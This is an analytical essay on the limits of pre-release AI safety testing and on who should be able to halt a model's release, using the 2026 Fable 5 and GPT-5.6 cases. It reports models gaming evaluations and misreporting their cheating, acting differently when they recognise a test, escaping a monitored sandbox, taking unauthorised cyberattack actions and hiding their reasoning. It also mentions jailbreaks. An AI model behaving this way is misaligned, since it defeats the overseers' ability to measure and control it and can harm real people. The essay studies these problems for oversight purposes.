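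Six of OpenAI's models could tell tests from real use fairly well. OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared the models' behaviour in a test of whether they respect warnings with similar situations in anonymised records of real programming work. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real cases.

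Surprisingly, all six behaved worse in the test, with success rates 10 to 37 percentage points lower than in real use. A likely reason is that some misidentified what the test was for. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly inferred that it should respect warnings, but only 23% of the time when it took the test to be about resisting malicious instructions.

So test awareness can make a model look better or worse than it is, and testers can't correct for it by always adjusting the results in the same direction. The test was still useful for comparing models, because those that scored better on it tended to do better in real use. However, the study matched test cases with real ones only roughly, and it covered only six models, all from one company.

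Anthropic also measures test awareness with tools that examine a model's internal workings. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated audit of Mythos 5.2, and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, these tools connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. But according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. Readers need that estimate most, because Mythos 5.2's good results still count for a lot if awareness mainly led it to voice a suspicion, but much less if awareness led it to drop harmful plans.

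Testers can't rely on a model to write down that it suspects a test. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without writing that down. UK AISI's December results make the second explanation harder to dismiss. GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing any working. No model the institute had tested earlier got beyond six-minute problems that way.

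UK AISI also had models try to leave a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

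These results concern monitoring during use, but they also matter for tests, because testers increasingly depend on automated monitors to find failures in long records. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the December findings, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

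Apollo Research (2026) describes the worst case, in which a model capable of deception recognises tests, appears harmless in them and behaves differently after release. OpenAI's study found something much less sinister, but it relied on noticing bad behaviour in real use, which a deceptive model would try to hide.

### Models that cheat

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. UK AISI defines cheating as breaking a test's rules or going outside its scope to get a result. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), AISI reported that every model it checked had tried to cheat in its hacking tests. The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, did so in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

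These figures are minimums, since the institute's automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not cheat more often, which suggests that training matters more than ability. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, because they did not consistently admit it and described it as wrong less than half the time.

UK AISI's staff read transcripts by hand before publishing results. As far as the institute knows, undetected cheating has not inflated any of its published scores. This is a good reason to trust those scores, but reading transcripts takes time, and the institute warns that pressure to work quickly could make it difficult.

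METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the treatment of cheating can change a result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Sol's estimated time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). The higher estimate is outside the range where METR considers its test reliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same software.

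*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. A strict warning reduced the tendency to cheat from 33% to 8.5%, but some of the warnings made four models cheat more. An earlier NIST audit found cheating in only 0.3% of the logs of Cybench, a common hacking benchmark. Newer models and closer reading of the logs may each explain part of the gap, so a low cheating rate is weak evidence that models rarely cheat unless the auditors explain how they looked for it.

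Cheating that inflates a model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation is in one way less harmful than an error that lowers it, because the inflated score leads to too much caution. In an alignment evaluation, the cheating is itself a finding. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported Sol's misbehaviour, since a company that catches this might also catch something worse. That reasoning is fair for behaviour as open as Sol's, but it is less reassuring for a model that hides what it does.

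### How long outside testers get

The dates that developers and evaluators disclose, mostly in system cards, give some idea of how long outside tests last. Every row of the table except the last comes from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which runs to April 2026. An AI model did most of the research for it, and miclchen checked some of the entries. The last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

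| Model | Launch | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
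| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks. Every period in the table is shorter. One of the longest, three weeks, is 15 business days.

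The table shows no steady decline in testing time, although some testers told Axios in July that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Both could be true, because many outside tests have no published duration and those that do may not be typical. Testers may also spend much of their time on a version that customers never get. SecureBio received updated launch candidates for GPT-6.2 Astra on November 6, a week before its final report was due and 11 days before the release.

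Apollo Research got its first snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before the launch. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it sensibly declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic could truthfully write that Apollo had access to the model, but a reader would be wrong to take this as Apollo's approval.

Access can also stop altogether. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that UK AISI regained early access 17 days after news broke that the White House had asked for American agencies to test first. That wait is longer than most of the testing periods in the table. ITPro reported that by late September, Anthropic had twice declined to submit a model to the institute within a month.

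### What the tests cost

UK AISI's newest hacking test, Zero Energy, simulates the well-protected network of a company doing sensitive research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it, and a model solved it the first time the institute used it, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The test can therefore still distinguish older models from newer ones, but it can compare the two Astra models' hacking ability only by speed and cost.

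A typical run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that rate, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and take more than five years if the tester ran them one after another. A tester with three weeks could finish only 32 that way. If the model misbehaved in none of them, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be about 9%.

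Running about 90 at once would fit all 3,000 into three weeks. However, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that outside testers often share a single connection to the model, with a usage cap. They reach the cap quickly and can't run large tests before the launch.

Harder tests also cost more to build. Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, an evaluation company that was asked to build a hacking test based on serious unpublished flaws. He told Axios that one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it.

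Testers are also in short supply. UK AISI has attracted good technical staff despite paying less than private companies, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching these staff.

Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, thinks testers get short periods and limited access because companies grant access voluntarily. "You have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. OpenAI's communications and legal team, for example, had to approve METR's summary of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. If Chan is right, a bigger budget would buy testers more computing power but not more time with the model. They would need a law or a contract that guarantees a minimum period.

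Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, wants outsiders to test models during training. This would give testers more time, but the model would be unfinished, so they would need to repeat at least some tests on the final version. Embedded assessments could make that easier.

### What tests found before release, and what came later

SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is a clear success. SecureBio tested an early version with the separate filters that block dangerous biology requests switched off. The model itself should still have refused the requests in one of the tests, but it rarely did. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings four days after getting access, and OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test.

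The danger to the public was limited because versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. But without SecureBio, the filters might have been the only effective protection against these requests.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that UK AISI has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The time its testers need to find a universal jailbreak has also risen sharply. This is consistent with developers learning from the tests, though they also had their own staff and their own reasons to improve.

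Developers catch some problems themselves. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart had become easier to jailbreak, and adjusted what they refuse. In thezvi's view, this only partly solved the problem.

A serious problem with Claude Mythos 5 surfaced after its release to trusted partners in June 2026. In July, the model took most of the unauthorised actions that UK AISI has disclosed from its own tests. It took such actions in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

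The behaviour appeared in nine of 43 trials, or 21%. At that rate, 15 trials under the same conditions would have had a 97% chance of showing it at least once, so the small number of trials can't explain why it was found only after the release. The conditions probably matter more. UK AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and disabled some safeguards, and some of its prompts were misconfigured. Tests cover only the situations that people set up, and this situation arose partly by mistake.

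The institute found the problem through its security team rather than by scoring the test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the team noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems on July 28. Scientific American reports that the institute had no purpose-built system for watching the tests live, and that some agents exceeded their instructions even when they could have finished the task as intended.

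UK AISI then recreated the test in simulation to find out why the model did this. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This is good advice, because a model that is wrong about what is simulated can do real damage.

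According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models recognising the evaluation. Both expert teams studied the same incident and still can't agree, so a regulator reading a summary of the results is unlikely to settle the question.

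GPT-5.6 Sol falls between the two groups. In June, before the model's wide release, the outside tester METR reported that it cheated at an unusual rate. Nobody followed up this warning sign with the right test until after the break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI measured how often the model would go beyond an authorised target and got 48%. The flaw reported in Claude Fable 5 also came to light after that model's release in June.

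These cases show that testing before release finds some serious problems and misses others. They can't show what share it finds, because nobody knows how many flaws these models have and developers are more likely to publicise the ones they fixed.

### What a passed test can support

Tests give much stronger evidence when they find a danger than when they don't. A model that takes over a simulated network can clearly do so, but one that fails might have succeeded with more time, better tools or a more skilful user. UK AISI therefore calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" for model ability.

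If Heron passes a good test, Larkfield can fairly claim that it rarely fails at tasks like those in the test, and that it does better than an earlier model that took the same test. A pass doesn't show that Heron is safe, because the test may have left out the situation that matters, or Heron may have detected that it was being tested and behaved differently. For a catastrophic failure, even a rate of one in a million could be too high. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower than that would take about three million trials without a failure, and no outside tester has time to run that many.

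The AI Security Institute gave an example of how to report a pass when it published reassuring results from one set of tests with a warning about models' growing awareness that they are being tested. It found no unprompted research sabotage in any of the models. When it gave them work in which sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

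Developers can extend testing by releasing a model gradually. Suppose Larkfield first gives Heron to partners who use it 100,000 times a day. After 30 days without a failure, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate at one in a million, or ten failures a day at ten million daily uses. Real use also avoids much of the problem of models recognizing that they are being tested. But this approach works only if somebody notices the failures, and it is the wrong way to look for a failure that could kill people.

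Several studies would help to settle how far anyone can rely on testing.

- **Planted flaws.** Larkfield could give testers copies of Heron with 20 known flaws, allowing some teams three days and others 20 business days. The difference in what they found would show how much the extra time is worth.
- **Two independent teams.** If one team finds 20 flaws in Heron, a second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is 30 (20 × 15 ÷ 10). The teams have found 25 between them, so about five remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to miss the hardest ones.
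- **Controlled tests of awareness.** Testers could give a model the same task in versions that look more and less like a test, and compare its behaviour. UK AISI has criticised many existing tests for scheming because they rely on anecdotes and lack hypotheses and control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*
- **Predictions checked against real use.** Developers could publish the failure rates they expect before a release, then let an outsider compare them with what happens. OpenAI's study of six models is a start, but it looked back at models already in use.

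The last of these would take the longest for the failures that matter most. To claim with 95% confidence that a disaster happens no more than once in 100 million uses, Larkfield would need 300 million uses without one. At ten million uses a day this takes a month, and by then Heron is already on sale.

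## Who should have the power to stop a release? The US interventions of June 2026

Because tests leave so much doubt, anyone with the power to stop a release has to use it with incomplete evidence, sometimes within hours. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw a model that was already on sale. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back a model.

### Claude Fable 5, June 9 to July 1

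Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and Mythos 5 to trusted partners. It had told the government about the launch several times, and officials had not objected, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

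Accounts of the next day differ. Officials say they spent hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. They had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for more time and information, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source at Anthropic says the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not explain the threat.

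At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded that the model stopped answering at 9:59 p.m., using a script that called it about once a minute.

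Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by June 16. On June 26 Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). He withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the filter blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time.

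Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick kept the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or "should circumstances change", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported.

### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, said the flaw gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety.

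Anthropic gave a much milder account, in which Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Nearly 150 security leaders also signed a letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

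The government can reasonably reply that a way around Fable 5's safeguards matters more than the same trick on Haiku, because Fable 5 has far more dangerous abilities. A technique that exposes only routine work at first might expose something worse after a week of effort, and officials could not rule that out in a day. This risk justified urgent testing, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the model offline for 18 days, since Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's special abilities and officials have published nothing that contradicts this.

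Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is accurate, it also counts against the government's decision, because the government's own testers thought well of even the old safeguards, which were supposedly too weak for the model to be sold safely.

Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique, which would help explain their haste. But *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) notes that the claim came from unnamed sources, and that Anthropic says the White House never raised it with the company.

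### GPT-5.6, June 26 to July 9

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company expected to stagger the release but did not expect officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to around 20 partners. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office requested these restrictions. A source told Axios that Lutnick also spoke to Sam Altman on June 24 to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

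The limited release began on June 26. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had agreed to this because it was the quickest way to a wider release, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default". CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the wider release, and the model went on general sale two days later.

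A White House official denied that the government had given its approval. The official said that "No such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions "rest entirely with the companies". This is legally correct, because Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory approval. But in June an administration official had told Axios that any model at Mythos level or above would need to go through the administration first. OpenAI had also just watched the government take its main rival's best model off the market. It could legally have refused, but it had good reason to expect trouble if it did.

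### Authority, evidence and appeal

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Export-control law, used in a new way | None, since it was a request |
| Evidence | Only verbal, according to Anthropic's statement on June 12 | A general concern about "Mythos-like" ability, and no specific flaw made public |
| Ways to object | Apply for a licence, negotiate or sue | Refuse |
| Length | About 18 days offline | 13 days of limited release |
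| Benefit | A filter against one technique, and promises from Anthropic | More time for CAISI's tests |

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company privately that it needs an export licence, starting immediately. He cited a statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technology, and a regulation meant to keep American products from foreign military intelligence services. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the regulation is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia, while the directive covered every foreigner.

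It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the user sends a question and gets an answer but never receives the model's parameters. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department advised companies that remote access to software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests the department did not already have that power. The department could argue that access is still an export because a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing, because the rules don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled programmer can reconstruct the source code from it.

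Experts disagree about how weak the legal basis was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) called it "plausible" before the letter became public, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told *Fortune* it was "very shaky legal ground".

No court has settled the question. Congress exempted export-control decisions from the law that normally lets judges review an agency's reasoning, so a challenger has to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. Anthropic did not join the suit. Its share sale was approaching, and it had more to gain from a quick deal than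 from a legal precedent.

### What the delays cost

Fable 5's withdrawal hurt people who had come to rely on it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that even companies with only American staff could face interruptions if their software called the model. Security teams lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and many foreign partners lost it for longer. The directive also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models, although the company might have needed some of those researchers to fix the safeguards.

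The cost to Anthropic is harder to estimate. The forecasting company FutureSearch put the low end of its range for Anthropic's value at about $627 billion during the ban and $720 billion after it. Its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion, which suggests that the ban mainly reduced what Anthropic would be worth if things went badly. Users were also slightly worse off after the model came back, because the new filter blocks more harmless programming requests.

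The political damage may last longer. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that other people can unplug infrastructure they control. An ally that can lose its best defensive tools overnight has a reason to build its own or buy from someone else.

GPT-5.6's delay was less disruptive because few customers had it yet, so nobody lost a tool they were already using. This is a good argument for reviewing a model before release, even for people who think both interventions were mistaken. But an emergency power would still be necessary, because some flaws appear only after a model goes on sale.

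### Did the cases show that government can act fast?

Officials could see the Fable 5 intervention as a success. Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday, and by Friday night the model was offline around the world, which is as fast as any bill in Congress would have achieved. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the intervention would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

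Speed is valuable when an attack is under way, but here it left little time to check the evidence. Anthropic's most important claim was that other models on sale could do the same things, and a capable tester could have checked this over a weekend. Restoring the model also took about 18 times as long as removing it. Whoever has the power to stop a model quickly therefore needs to be able to correct a mistake just as quickly.

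### Would a statute have helped?

Anthropic had wanted the government to have this kind of power. In June, days before the directive, Amodei wrote that officials should be able to block a dangerous model on the basis of outside assessments, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the directive, the company repeated this position in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), asking for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Rozenshtein also thinks Congress should set the standards and the procedure.

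Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick 12 questions on June 18. They asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether the department had tested them all against one standard, what would end the restriction and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026)). The bills that would create a power to block models could sensibly settle these matters in advance.

The criteria would have to be realistic. If any way around a safeguard were grounds for removal, no frontier model could stay on sale, because testers keep finding them in all of them. Anthropic has proposed scoring each technique on four points:

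1. how far it takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
2. how many kinds of attack it helps with
3. how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
4. how easily others could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. Anthropic is drafting this scoring system with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all have products to protect, so a public body should have the final say on it. *Fable's Return and Fallout* calls for any process to be predictable but raises the concern that large companies would shape it to let only a few models through. It comes from DeepLearning.AI, an education company whose founder sits on Amazon's board.

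Written rules are not enough if nobody can enforce them. The four representatives asked whether Lutnick had skipped a consultation that the export statute requires. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no review by other agencies had taken place and that none was required. Congress couldn't make the department go back and consult anyone.

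### Was it a punishment?

The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of "fear-mongering". Early in 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they couldn't agree, the administration told all federal agencies to stop using the models. It also labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which it had never done to an American business before, and Anthropic went to court.

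Relations improved in April, when Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei. They worsened again over who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that officials approved a list of 111 organisations, and that Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released.

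That last detail supports both sides. It suggests that some officials had a security concern unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but it also makes Amazon's report look more like a trigger for the controls than the reason for them.

Other evidence also points to hostility. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out "forever". GPT-5.5 stayed on sale even though Anthropic said it could do everything described in Amazon's report.

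On the other side, Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute and said that the matter "should be easily resolved". The complaint came from a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. The administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable dispute, and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. It treated OpenAI more gently, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, had agreed to what officials asked.

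Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for Trump, said he could not tell whether he was seeing "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The public evidence doesn't settle the question, but it does show that the power to stop a release could be misused, whether or not it was here. Lutnick did not have to publish his reasons, consult other agencies or persuade a judge, so an official who wanted to punish a company could have done the same thing.

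### Who else could hold the veto

| Holder | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Full access to the model and staff | Low, because delay costs the company money | Hours | Mainly to shareholders |
| Independent evaluator | Good if the developer gives access, but no state secrets | Fairly high, if it doesn't need the developer's goodwill | Days or weeks | To its own board and donors |
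| Government agency | Secret intelligence, but few technical staff | Free of the developer, but not of the president | Hours to weeks | To elected politicians |
| Court | Little, so it relies on experts | High | Days for an emergency order, often years for a final one | Published reasons and appeals |
| Legislature | Little about any one model | Mixed, because companies lobby it | Months or years | To voters |

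A board should keep the power to stop its own company's models, since it can act fastest and knows the most about them. But it can't be the only body with that power, because Anthropic's leaders were judging their own product when they refused to withdraw Fable 5. They may have been right, but outsiders had no way of knowing that on June 12.

Independent evaluators are better placed to judge the evidence than to order a release stopped. Moussouris had formed an opinion of Amazon's report by the day after the directive, which shows that an outside expert can work quickly when given the documents. But voters can't remove an evaluator that blocks a useful model for a year, and a company that it wrongly shut down could easily bankrupt it with a lawsuit. A legislature has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable, but it can't examine every new model.

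That leaves agencies and courts, which could share the power as they do under American surveillance law. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance of a suspected foreign agent immediately, but must apply within seven days to a special court that can examine secret evidence. Under a similar rule, Lutnick could still have stopped Fable 5 on June 12, but by June 19 he would have had to convince a judge to keep it offline. The surveillance court usually hears only the government's side and approves nearly every request, so a court for AI models would also need to hear from the developer.

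How the holders of this power combine their decisions matters as much as who they are. Suppose an agency and a panel of evaluators each block 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and make their mistakes independently. If either can stop a release, they block 96% of dangerous models but also 19% of safe ones. If both must agree, they block only 1% of safe models but let through 36% of dangerous ones. One option is to let either impose a pause of a few days, when a mistake does little harm, and require both to agree to a longer one. Having two decision-makers helps less if both rely on the same report, as they might have relied on Amazon's.

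### What evidence would help to choose

The most useful document would be the National Security Agency's assessment of Amazon's findings, even in summary. If it showed that the technique could unlock Mythos 5's most dangerous abilities, the case for giving an agency the first decision would be much stronger, because Anthropic's own tests would have missed that risk. If the agency only confirmed that the technique worked, outside experts would have been at least as good a guide as the agency.

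Researchers could also compare the groups that might hold the power to stop a release. They could collect 50 reports of flaws in different companies' models, remove the companies' names, and ask agency staff, independent evaluators and developers' safety teams to rate how dangerous each flaw was. Later tests would show whose ratings were most accurate. Officials could also rate some of the reports with the names left on, which would show whether they are harder on companies they dislike.

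Future cases will also provide evidence about whether officials were punishing Anthropic. Suppose someone finds a similar flaw in a model from a company on good terms with the White House. If officials again demand the model's removal within 90 minutes, punishment will seem a less likely motive. If they give the company a month to fix the flaw, the case for making officials justify a stop to a judge will be much stronger.
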